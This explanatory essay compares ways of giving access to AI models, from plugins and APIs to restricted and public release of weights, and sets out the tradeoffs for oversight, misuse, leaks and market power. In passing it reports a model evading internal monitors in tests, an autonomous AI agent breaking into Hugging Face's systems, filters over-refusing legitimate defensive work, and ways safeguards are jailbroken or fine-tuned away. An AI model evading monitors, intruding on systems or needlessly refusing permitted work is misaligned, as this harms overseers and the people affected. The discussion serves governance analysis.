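# Sharing model weights or hosting the model: testing, oversight and the risk of leaks

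## What a provider can share: plugins, hosted models and weights

A firm that wants to summarise contracts or sort job applications will often build its own software around a large AI model that another company has trained. The company that trained the model is the provider, and the firm building on it is a downstream developer. The provider chooses whether the downstream developer can add an extension to the provider's own product, connect to a model on the provider's machines, or have a copy of the model. That choice largely determines what each company can later check, change or stop.

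### What weights are

A model's weights are numbers, often many billions of them. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), a report for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, borrows a comparison between a model and a network of knobs wired together. A sentence or an image goes in, the knobs control a huge number of very simple calculations, layer after layer, and an output comes out. To train the network, engineers give it an input for which they already have the desired output, measure how far off the actual output is, and adjust the knobs to bring the next attempt a little closer. The weights are the positions of the knobs when training stops.

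Anyone with a model's weights can run the same model if they also have the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units the model works on), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run it on any input. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) includes all of these in its definition of an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Such a model can run without the provider's servers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is on the phone.

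Running a large model takes powerful hardware. In October 2026 the French company Mistral put the weights of a trillion-parameter model on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). At one byte per weight, the model fills a terabyte of memory, far more than an ordinary personal computer has. Even so, running a model costs little compared with developing one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, which a person with a copy of the weights doesn't have to spend again.

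The weights do not show how the provider made them. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) therefore distinguishes open weights, which anyone can download and run, from open source, which adds the training data and code. Most releases that companies call open are only open weights. Mozilla examined sixteen notable ones and found none that included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source.

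### Four arrangements and one recruitment tool

A provider can let others build on its model through a plugin or an API, by sharing the weights only with chosen recipients, or by releasing them publicly. An API lets a developer's software send requests to the model and receive its outputs.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Who sees the queries | Who can change the model | Who pays for the hardware |
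|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin | Provider | Provider; the developer sees only what reaches its plugin | Provider | Provider |
| API | Provider | Provider and developer | Provider; the developer can fine-tune if the provider offers it | Provider, which usually charges the developer for use |
| Restricted sharing | Recipient | Recipient | Recipient, within the terms of the contract | Recipient |
| Public release | Anyone with a copy | Whoever runs that copy | Anyone with a copy | Whoever runs that copy |

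An example from Brown (2023) illustrates the table. The paper, *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, was written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies data and AI. In the example, a software firm builds a recruitment tool on another company's general-purpose model. It sells the tool to employers and recruitment agencies, which feed in applicants' CVs and use the output in deciding whom to hire. In Brown's version, the firm uses the model through an API. The plugin, restricted and public versions that follow are adaptations of that example.

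With a plugin, the recruiter works in the provider's chat product and switches on the firm's extension, which might fetch a job description or interview notes and pass them to the model. The recruiter's conversation, including CVs, runs through the provider's product, and the firm sees only what the product passes to the extension. The firm cannot choose the model version or change its settings. If the candidate summaries are poor, it can do little more than reword what its extension sends and complain to the provider.

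An API lets the firm build its own website, and the recruiter may never learn whose model it uses. The firm's software sends each CV to the provider's machines with the firm's instructions and receives a summary or a score. Brown's firm also fine-tunes the model, which means training it more so that its weights change. The firm supplies data from its clients, and the provider runs the training on its own machines and keeps the altered weights. *The value chain of general-purpose AI* (Küspert, Moës and Dunlop, 2023), an earlier text from the same institute, notes that some providers share only the output, while others give full freedom to fine-tune for a specific task. The provider typically charges a subscription or a price per use and supplies the hardware as part of the service.

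Under restricted sharing, the provider sends the firm a copy of the weights, and the firm installs it on machines that it owns or rents. Küspert and her co-authors list the sale of such copies among the less common business models of the time. The arrangement also matches one of seven basic supply chains that Brown takes from a study by the Centre for European Policy Studies, in which a developer sells a complete system with direct access to the underlying model, and the buyer trains it on its own data. The CVs stay with the firm, and the provider sees none of them unless the contract requires the firm to report. A clause against altering the model is legally binding, but it does not make alteration technically impossible. The firm also takes on work that the provider used to do. Brown says this arrangement implies a buyer with the staff to monitor the system and deal with its risks, and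 a small recruitment firm may not have them.

After a public release, the recruitment firm is in much the same position, except that it does not have to ask the provider for the weights. Its closest rival can download them too, as can a university group that wants to test the model for bias against older applicants or a fraudster who wants to write fake job offers. Küspert and colleagues call the dealings between provider and developer a one-off interaction, in which the provider uploads the files and the developer downloads them. The weights may come with a licence, which may limit how people use them. A firm without suitable hardware can rent access from a hosting company that runs the public weights. For the firm, this feels much like using the provider's API, except that the host sees the CVs instead of the provider.

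### Where this way of sorting releases comes from

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) proposed a six-level scale for the long-running debate over "open" and "closed" AI. Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, based it on systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022. The first level is the fully closed system, which nobody outside the organisation can use. The second is gradual or staged release, which OpenAI used in 2019 when it released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. The remaining levels are hosted access through a ready-made interface, cloud-based or API access, downloadable access, and the fully open system with all its components. Solaiman argues that outsiders can audit and study more open systems more easily, but developers find the risks harder to control. Solaiman treats gating as a further choice, in which a provider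 limits hosted, API or downloadable access to selected people. Restricted sharing is therefore downloadable access limited in this way.

Later in 2023, Brammer built on that scale with the help of a working group, a survey and interviews with experts, and arrived at seven levels, numbered from 0 to 6:

- 0: fully closed
- 1: publication of a technical paper, which can help others rebuild the model
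- 2: query API access, for outputs only
- 3: modular API access, which gives more insight into the model
- 4: gated download
- 5: download without a gate
- 6: fully open

The report then rated each level for six kinds of risk. The rating for malicious use rises from low at level 0 to high at level 6, while the rating for reinforcing bias goes up and down between levels. Where research was missing, the working group relied on its collective judgement, so those ratings are better read as expert opinion than as measurement.

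Neither scale fits the recruitment tool perfectly. Neither has a separate level for plugins. The nearest match is Solaiman's hosted access, where users can do little beyond what the interface prescribes. Brown's firm fine-tunes through an API, but Brammer's modular API has controls that prevent fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers this case by listing API access to fine-tuning as a separate option. The levels also show only what a provider has made available, not who can use it. *Beyond Release* (2025) argues that access also depends on resources, usability and utility. Mistral's trillion weights are public, but a recruitment firm cannot run them without the right servers or the money to rent them.

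Even so, the scales are still in use, and *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) uses Solaiman's to show how varied companies' strategies are. But drawing the gradient as a smooth line makes the steps look equally important for control. The step from API to download matters most, because that is when the weights leave the provider's machines.

### Three kinds of oversight

"Oversight" can mean three things here. The provider monitors how people use its model, the downstream developer examines the model its product depends on, and regulators and independent researchers examine both companies and the model. Sharing the weights affects each of these differently, so arguments about whether it helps or harms "oversight" easily go wrong.

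*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer who hosts a model can do: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. Once somebody downloads the weights, the provider loses all of these powers over that copy. Suppose the recruitment firm's instructions tell the model to mark down applicants with foreign-sounding names. A provider running the model behind an API can discover this by checking its logs, and can then cut the firm off. A provider that gave the firm the weights under a contract has to hear about it from someone else before it can invoke the contract, and a provider that published the weights may not know that the firm exists.

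Downstream developers mostly gain control when a provider shares the weights. Küspert and colleagues point out that a firm working through an API may face limits on how far it can evaluate or retrain the model, whereas a firm with an openly released model can inspect and change the values set in training. The firm with the weights also controls when the model changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the host's ability to roll out a fix to every user at once as an advantage of hosting. But the recruitment firm might object if an update shifted its candidates' scores overnight. With its own copy, it could keep the old version, including any flaws, until it chose to replace it. It may still need information that the weights don't provide. Brown observes that a company that has retrained a bought-in system will probably still need to know how the supplier trained the original,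 on what data, and how the supplier tested it.

Sharing weights helps researchers study a model but makes it harder for regulators and researchers to find out how people use it. Public release lets any researcher with the skill and the hardware study the model without asking permission, which is the benefit Solaiman sees at the open end of the scale. Restricted sharing helps much less, because only the chosen recipients get a copy. While the provider hosts the model, all customers' queries pass through one company, which a regulator can question. Brown cites legal scholars who see AI services sold at this scale as a possible point for regulators to step in. When many firms run their own copies, any records of use are scattered among them, and some firms will keep none.

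Brown also reports research suggesting that the most important aid to accountability is a snapshot of the system as it was when the harm occurred. If a rejected applicant complains after eight months, a recruitment firm that holds the model's weights can produce the exact model that scored the CV, provided it saved that version. A firm that uses the model through an API needs the provider to have saved it.

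### Which weights can leak

Weights leak when they reach people the provider has not allowed to have them. Published weights cannot leak in this sense, because the provider allows anyone to have them, but users can still break the licence. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions an alleged breach: the use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade.

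All other weights are restricted, including those behind a plugin or an API. They are stored on the provider's machines, where an intruder or an employee might copy them, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats theft and leakage of closed weights separately from deliberate release. Restricted sharing adds more places they can leak from. Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers case by case in February 2023, and the weights were online about a week after it began taking requests.

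A model can also have both public and private versions. Suppose the recruitment firm downloads a public model, fine-tunes it on its clients' hiring records and keeps the result private. The original can't leak because it is already public, but the firm's version can, and it may contain traces of those records.

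## The case for keeping the weights with the provider

A provider that hands over a copy of its weights cannot take it back. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an alternative. Under structured access, the provider decides who may use the model and for what, and withholds whatever users would need to alter it or build their own version.

Weights are information that people can read, copy and pass on, but on a suitable computer they are also a tool. Shevlane argues that when a tool has both good and bad uses, no amount of published information will allow only the good ones, because users either know too little to run the model or know enough to run it for any purpose. Researchers at Microsoft faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output they thought was often offensive. They published the model but held back the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The chatbot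 then worked fully for people who found a substitute online and not at all for everyone else.

Hosting lets customers use a model without giving them its weights, which Shevlane compares to giving someone a keycard that opens only some rooms of a building. It also protects the provider's other safeguards. A provider can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals out. Shevlane considered sending customers locked copies, such as encrypted weights that work only with a secret key, but called this an "uphill struggle" because the provider has little control over software on someone else's computer.

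### Substitutes for publication

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, applied this reasoning to the most powerful models. They accepted that open release had so far done more good than harm, and did not say that the models of 2023 were too dangerous to publish. But they expected that some later models could help people make biological weapons or attack vital infrastructure, and argued that developers should not publish those, at least at first.

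Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that publishing a model favours attackers, though they expect the balance to vary from model to model. Publishing ordinary software tends to help defenders, because a patch usually removes a flaw completely and automatic updates spread the patch. A fix to a model is rarely complete, and users may refuse it because safety updates often remove something the model could do before. For example, a person who wants nude pictures from an image generator will keep the old version.

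They also asked why people want open models, and proposed other ways to meet each aim.

| Aim of publication | Substitutes | Weaknesses that Seger and colleagues concede |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Releasing larger versions in stages behind an API; vetted auditors; rewards for members of the public who report faults | Providers may choose friendly auditors; an API may hide some faults |
| New products and research | Plugins that someone reviews before launch; research APIs with deeper access; downloads for vetted recipients | Providers can steer research through the permissions they grant; downloads can leak |
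| Wider control over AI | Citizens' assemblies; publicly chosen oversight boards; regulation | Industry may capture the regulator |

The evidence for these substitutes was thin in 2023. OpenAI had tried a reward scheme for ChatGPT, with $20,000 of API credit as prizes. It drew more than 1,500 submissions but turned up few problems that the company's own testers had missed. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that their alternatives may not make up for everything people lose when a provider keeps a model closed.

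### The provider's controls, from sign-up to withdrawal

A tester working for a hospital and an extortionist could both ask a hosted model to find a way into the hospital's booking system, in the same words, so the provider can't tell them apart from the request alone. Identity checks are meant to help with this. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the checks for a programme that gives approved defenders stronger tools. OpenAI verifies who they are, requires legal attestations and restricts them to approved uses. Since September 2026 it has also required individual members to sign in with a hardware security key, which makes their accounts harder to steal. Such checks can fail, and unauthorised people have used Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations.

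**Usage limits** make bulk misuse harder. A spammer needs thousands of messages, and a competitor needs a great many of a model's answers to train a new model on them, a practice called distillation. Shevlane suggested quotas partly to prevent such copying. According to Fortune (2026), the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that the Chinese company Moonshot had used outputs from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train its open-weight model Kimi K3. If so, Moonshot copied some of Fable 5's capabilities even though Anthropic kept the weights.

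**Filters** check requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user, and can block an exchange or send it to a weaker model. They are a second line of defence when the model's training fails, for instance because a user has found a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round its refusals. A provider can also vary the rules by user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

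Logs help the provider detect misuse that no single message reveals. Each of an extortionist's questions, for example, might look like routine maintenance until someone reads the whole series. Anthropic therefore keeps usage data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*. This is awkward for customers with confidential material, so the company is preparing a version in which automated monitoring runs on records in the customer's own infrastructure. Monitoring can also catch the model doing something nobody authorised. OpenAI monitors Astra for this whenever customers have it use tools, but Astra sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors in tests that pushed it to do so.

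Once the provider finds a violation, it can **ban the account**, which stops a user who would otherwise keep trying until something worked. A ban is only as effective as the identity check that keeps the same person from signing up again.

A provider that hosts its model can correct faults, such as a newly discovered jailbreak, by retraining the model or adding a filter. The fix reaches every user at once, so nobody can keep using the old version to get around it.

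**Withdrawal** is for faults that the provider can't fix quickly, or that are too serious to leave in place while it tries. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. If a similar fault were found in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but the existing copies would still work. The GPT-4o case is evidence that hosting helps a provider repair damage, but poor evidence that it prevents damage, since the faulty update had already passed OpenAI's checks and reached the public.

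A far larger withdrawal followed in 2026. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls. No such order could have switched off copies that people had already downloaded. But a recruitment firm that had built its tool on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model for almost three weeks through no fault of its own.

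### Project Glasswing and the programmes that followed

The best-known example of restricted hosted access is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that the company feared its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic let organisations that maintain important software use the model to find and fix their own flaws first, instead of selling it to everyone. The named launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic later added about 150 more, in over fifteen countries, chosen by how much damage an attack on their code could do. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

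When a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers and defenders get the model on the same day. Glasswing gave defenders a head start. OpenAI's president, Brockman, similarly says in *The Defender’s Window*, a post from August 2026, that OpenAI began releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders to give them an advantage over attackers. He adds that open-weight models were only a few months behind.

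Some independent evidence suggests that the head start was real. In July 2026 the American and British AI safety institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target. The most capable proprietary models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. But the lead was shrinking. In August the Chinese company Z.ai reported that its new model, GLM-5.3, scored 54.4% on the same benchmark, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5.

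Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks so that selected security partners could test the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The company acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model after publication.

By the autumn, both American companies were selling strong models to the public while reserving the riskiest abilities for vetted customers. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it said that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Anthropic's November models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model. Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block or limit it in areas such as cybersecurity and biology,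 while Mythos is for vetted cyber defenders and life scientists. Anthropic says it limits access because people could misuse abilities at this level to mount cyberattacks or make dangerous weapons.

### What the companies gain

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic argues that all weights should stay private. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and later signed a July 2026 letter defending open-weight models, which Willison (2026) describes in *Open letters about AI development*. Anthropic did not sign, but that month it published a statement of its position by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposes a ban. He worries about powerful ones because it is very hard to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and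 would use the results to judge whether open ones are riskier.

Both companies earn money from hosting. Anthropic charges from $8 per million tokens sent to Mythos 5.2 and $40 per million it produces. Customers with their own copies would not pay these fees. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to gain if governments scrutinize open ones more closely. Amodei denies that the aim is protection from competition, and points out that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing to stop criminals.

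The commercial motive matters more when outsiders can't easily test a claim, such as one about how dangerous an unreleased model is or how well a company's filters work. It doesn't weaken the point about recall, because anyone can check that.

### Filters that block too much and catch too little

OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work". Hugging Face had this problem in July 2026, when it was under attack and turned to a Chinese open-weight model because it could not get help from an American one. Safeguards have also affected ordinary programmers. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said it would hand some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to the older Opus 4.8 (RANE, 2026).

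The companies respond by giving different customers different rules. OpenAI measured the effect with requests for advanced techniques such as getting round a login. Its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them. Approved defenders in the programme's first tier, Daybreak Blue, use the same model without the outer filters, and it still completed only 2.0%, so most of the refusals came from the model's own training. For the second tier, Daybreak Red, OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95.0%. The results show how much a provider can withhold from the public while still offering it to a few customers, but not how often real defenders meet a refusal, because OpenAI wrote the test itself and filled it with extreme requests.

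Tiers help only people who already have approval. Brockman sensibly advises security teams to apply before they need the tools, but that does not help a small hospital that first hears of the programme during an attack. Outside the restricted fields, ordinary users may lose little. On one benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

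Filters also miss things, as the Amazon researchers showed, but supporters of hosting reply that an imperfect filter is better than one the user can delete. Seger and colleagues give the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator first released with a safety filter that users could easily disable. A host that learns of a bypass can block it and may have a record of who used the bypass. This reply is weaker when the provider also sells fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers undermined a hosted model's safeguards through the provider's own fine-tuning service.

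The reply is even weaker against a skilled attacker who can use a comparable open-weight model. Restrictions will not stop sophisticated actors from obtaining advanced capabilities, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) argues, and they may favour large AI companies. The protection a filter gives therefore depends on how far the hosted model is ahead of the best open-weight model.

### Power in a few firms

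If a handful of companies host the best models, those companies decide who may use them and for what, and may choose what suits their own business. In June 2026 Anthropic had a policy that would have covertly limited the use of Fable 5 for developing competing AI models. Researchers protested, and the company said it would make the limits visible, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Under the original policy, a researcher who got a poor answer would have had trouble telling whether the model was weak or Anthropic was holding it back.

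Shevlane anticipated the objection and answered that the provider need not have final authority. Just as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children, they could set rules on which capabilities a provider may offer to whom. They could also require it to give outside researchers access. Shevlane also doubts that publication spreads power in the way its supporters hope. It lets each user do as they like with the model, but gives nobody a say in what others do with it. And many AI tools mainly help people who already have authority, money or data. An employee, for example, can't simply start using surveillance software to monitor the boss. Seger and colleagues similarly conclude that publication lets more people take part in developing AI, but does little to give the wider public influence over how society governs it.

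These are good reasons not to equate open weights with democracy, but they are weaker justifications for the power that hosting gives the provider. Researchers who can study published weights without permission act as a check on the provider, even if they have no vote. Seger and colleagues saw this problem and suggested that an independent body decide which researchers get access. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that access programmes could entrench inequalities between research institutions, and recommends common standards for granting access. In 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI still ran their own vetting programmes. The US government overruled a provider when it imposed the export controls in June, but customers around the world had no more say in that decision than in Anthropic's own.

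## The case for publishing the weights

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run, study and change the model without asking the company that trained it. Supporters of publication see this as the main benefit, because users don't have to trust the company's own account of the model and nobody can later take their copies away. The same freedom is what supporters of hosting consider the main danger of public release.

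*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) identifies five properties that set open-weight models apart. More people can get the model, adapt it freely and run it on their own machines. The publisher cannot withdraw it and normally cannot see how people use it. Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or distribute such models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but the paper acknowledges limits to most of the benefits it claims.

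| Claimed benefit | Properties behind it | Limits that Kapoor and colleagues concede |
|---|---|---|
| More people decide what a model may do | Wider access, customisation | None |
| Innovation | Wider access, customisation, local use | Publishers see little user feedback; scattered use loses economies of scale |
| Science | Wider access, customisation | Many studies also need the training data |
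| Transparency | Wider access | Nobody has to look; weights do not reveal data sources or effects on society |
| Less uniformity and market concentration | Wider access, customisation | The markets for chips and computing stay concentrated |

Once the weights are published, the publisher cannot withdraw the model or monitor its use. Kapoor and colleagues discuss these limits mainly as sources of risk and hardly mention them among these benefits, but events in 2026 gave advocates reasons to value them.

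In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time. In its report, which an executive order had required, the agency credited open weights with bringing less wealthy groups into AI research, loosening a few companies' hold on the market and letting people use a model without sending data to a third party. It did not rule out later restrictions, and advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. The agency was judging the models of 2024, which could do far less than those of 2026.

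Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, make much the same case for models at or near the frontier. They wrote it for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models and so has an interest in the conclusion. Even so, they want publishers to set stricter limits before release than hosts do, because publishers lose most of their controls afterwards. They also say the benefits alone cannot settle whether a developer should publish a particular model.

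### Examination without permission

When a model is hosted, the host decides how much of it outsiders can examine. If the weights are published, researchers can study the model's internal computations as well as its answers, which some work on interpretability (how a model arrives at its outputs) requires. Tse and colleagues add that testers can attack a public model with the same tools a criminal would use. Testers can also check whether the model behaves as its developer claims.

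Hosting can obstruct other kinds of research too. Kapoor and colleagues cite a project that used language models to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed. Hosts also retire old models, after which nobody can repeat experiments that used them.

But as Kapoor and colleagues accept, public weights make it possible to evaluate a model without guaranteeing that anyone will. The download figures for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, don't show how many people tested the model rather than just using it. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on a public model may assume that somebody else has already checked the model for bias, and every other firm may assume the same. Examiners also can't answer some questions with the weights alone. A high benchmark score may mean only that the training data contained the test questions, and an examiner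 needs the data to rule that out.

Supporters of publishing weights cite past research to show that outsiders notice what developers miss, such as Latanya Sweeney's 2013 study of racial bias in online advertising and Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 tests of commercial face-analysis software. This evidence is weaker than it looks because those researchers studied closed products from the outside. Their work is a good argument for independent scrutiny, but it also shows that outsiders can find serious faults without the weights.

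Advocates can reply that a few examiners are enough, since one researcher who finds a fault can publish it for everyone who uses the model. The researcher needs no approval, whereas a host may choose friendly auditors, as Seger and colleagues conceded. Kapoor and colleagues also point to a 2023 index in which the major open developers tended to be more transparent than the closed ones, though this may only reflect what sort of company publishes weights. The reply is convincing for a famous model that many laboratories study, but much less so for the many altered versions of it, which perhaps nobody but their makers will ever test.

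### Keeping data in-house

A hospital or a bank may have to keep its records on its own premises. If it runs a model with published weights there, no other company needs to see the records.

In July 2026, Hugging Face was investigating a break-in to part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent had gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The investigators wanted to use AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, and they first tried leading models through commercial APIs. But the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

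The team then ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

Better vetting might have prevented the blocked requests. A provider that had already approved Hugging Face as a defender could have relaxed its filters, as OpenAI does for members of its Daybreak programme. But Hugging Face would still have sent the log to the provider's machines.

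Hugging Face said that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised having a capable model vetted and ready before an attack. It did not know at the time whether the attacker had used a hosted model or an open-weight one, so the disclosure doesn't show whether open weights helped the defence more than the attack. Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because its business is distributing open models, and it had the machines and staff to run one immediately.

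### Keeping access to the model

A customer can lose access to a hosted model for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows how suddenly this can happen. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, three days after the models' launch, and barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees from using them. A US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

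Anthropic complied but objected. It said that the bypass that prompted the order had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic later tested several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and reported that they found the same flaws. If that is right, the order took the models away from customers without removing the ability that had caused the alarm.

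On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls altogether. Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic promised to give designated government partners expanded early access to future models so that they could test them before release. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

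A recruitment firm that relied on Fable 5 would therefore have got back a slightly different product from the one it lost. But nobody could download Fable 5, so the firm's choice was between a strong hosted model that might disappear and an open-weight one that would stay available. The interruption was short, and Anthropic's other models remained available. For most firms, the interruption is a reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve, and perhaps test it occasionally, rather than give up hosted models.

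Downloading a model also doesn't guarantee access to the next version. The publisher may keep that version private, or a government may forbid its publication. Kapoor and colleagues note that a publisher can work with download sites to stop further distribution of a model. Existing copies survive, but a firm that had planned to download the model later may no longer be able to get it.

### Anthropic's influence over Claude

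In September 2026 a US appeals court accepted that a provider's continuing influence over its model could be a security risk to a customer, in this case the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, demanded that the company accept all lawful uses, and it refused. In March he formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

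Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the department's reasons as the court described them. A senior official pointed to Anthropic's refusal and to its power to change how Claude behaves. The official also described an episode in which one of the company's executives had asked questions about how a contractor used Claude in a military operation abroad. The official wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode reflected a misunderstanding.

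The court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Under a 2018 law on government purchasing, a supply-chain risk includes the risk that someone may manipulate a product so that it no longer works as the customer needs. The majority held that this definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though they did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions. Anthropic had argued that it had no back door or remote switch for turning Claude off, but the judges answered that it shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot use systems that stay "trapped in amber". The judges could also consider that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

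Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" covers intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, and that the law was not meant for a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product. A federal judge in California had already ruled against the Pentagon over a parallel designation under a different law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the California judge found the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism.

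The appeals ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

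The ruling supports publication only indirectly, because the judges were not comparing hosted and published models. But the majority accepted, as advocates of open weights do, that a customer depends on the provider even when the provider has no off switch. With its own copy of a model, the department could keep a version it had tested and retrain it to refuse less. It would still need somebody to supply newer versions, which is the judges' point about amber.

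An organisation that wants to run the model itself, such as a hospital that wants to keep its records on its own premises, needs only its own copy of the weights. The provider could supply that copy under a contract without publishing the weights. Publication goes further because users don't need the provider's agreement, which a provider may well refuse if it objects to their plans.

### Spreading power

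Publication matters most to people who could never negotiate such a contract. Training the Llama 2 models took Meta 3.3 million hours of computing on specialised chips. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that this would have cost about $6 million at the early 2024 rental price of $1.80 an hour. Because Meta published the weights, a start-up or a university could build on the models without paying for that training. The saving is far larger for a leading model in 2026.

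Part of the case for publishing the weights is that people who build on the model can decide for themselves what behaviour is acceptable, whereas the developer of a closed model decides for all its users. An addiction clinic, for example, might want franker answers about drugs than a cautious general-purpose model gives. Tse and colleagues also mention speakers of languages that large providers might neglect, and communities in developing regions that could study and adapt advanced models.

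Shevlane objected that publication lets each user do as they like but gives nobody a say in what others do. That is true, and people harmed by someone else's altered model gain nothing from being able to alter their own. But customers who can switch to a good public model have some influence over a provider even without a vote, because the provider has an incentive to offer reasonable terms to those who stay. That incentive is stronger when the public model is better.

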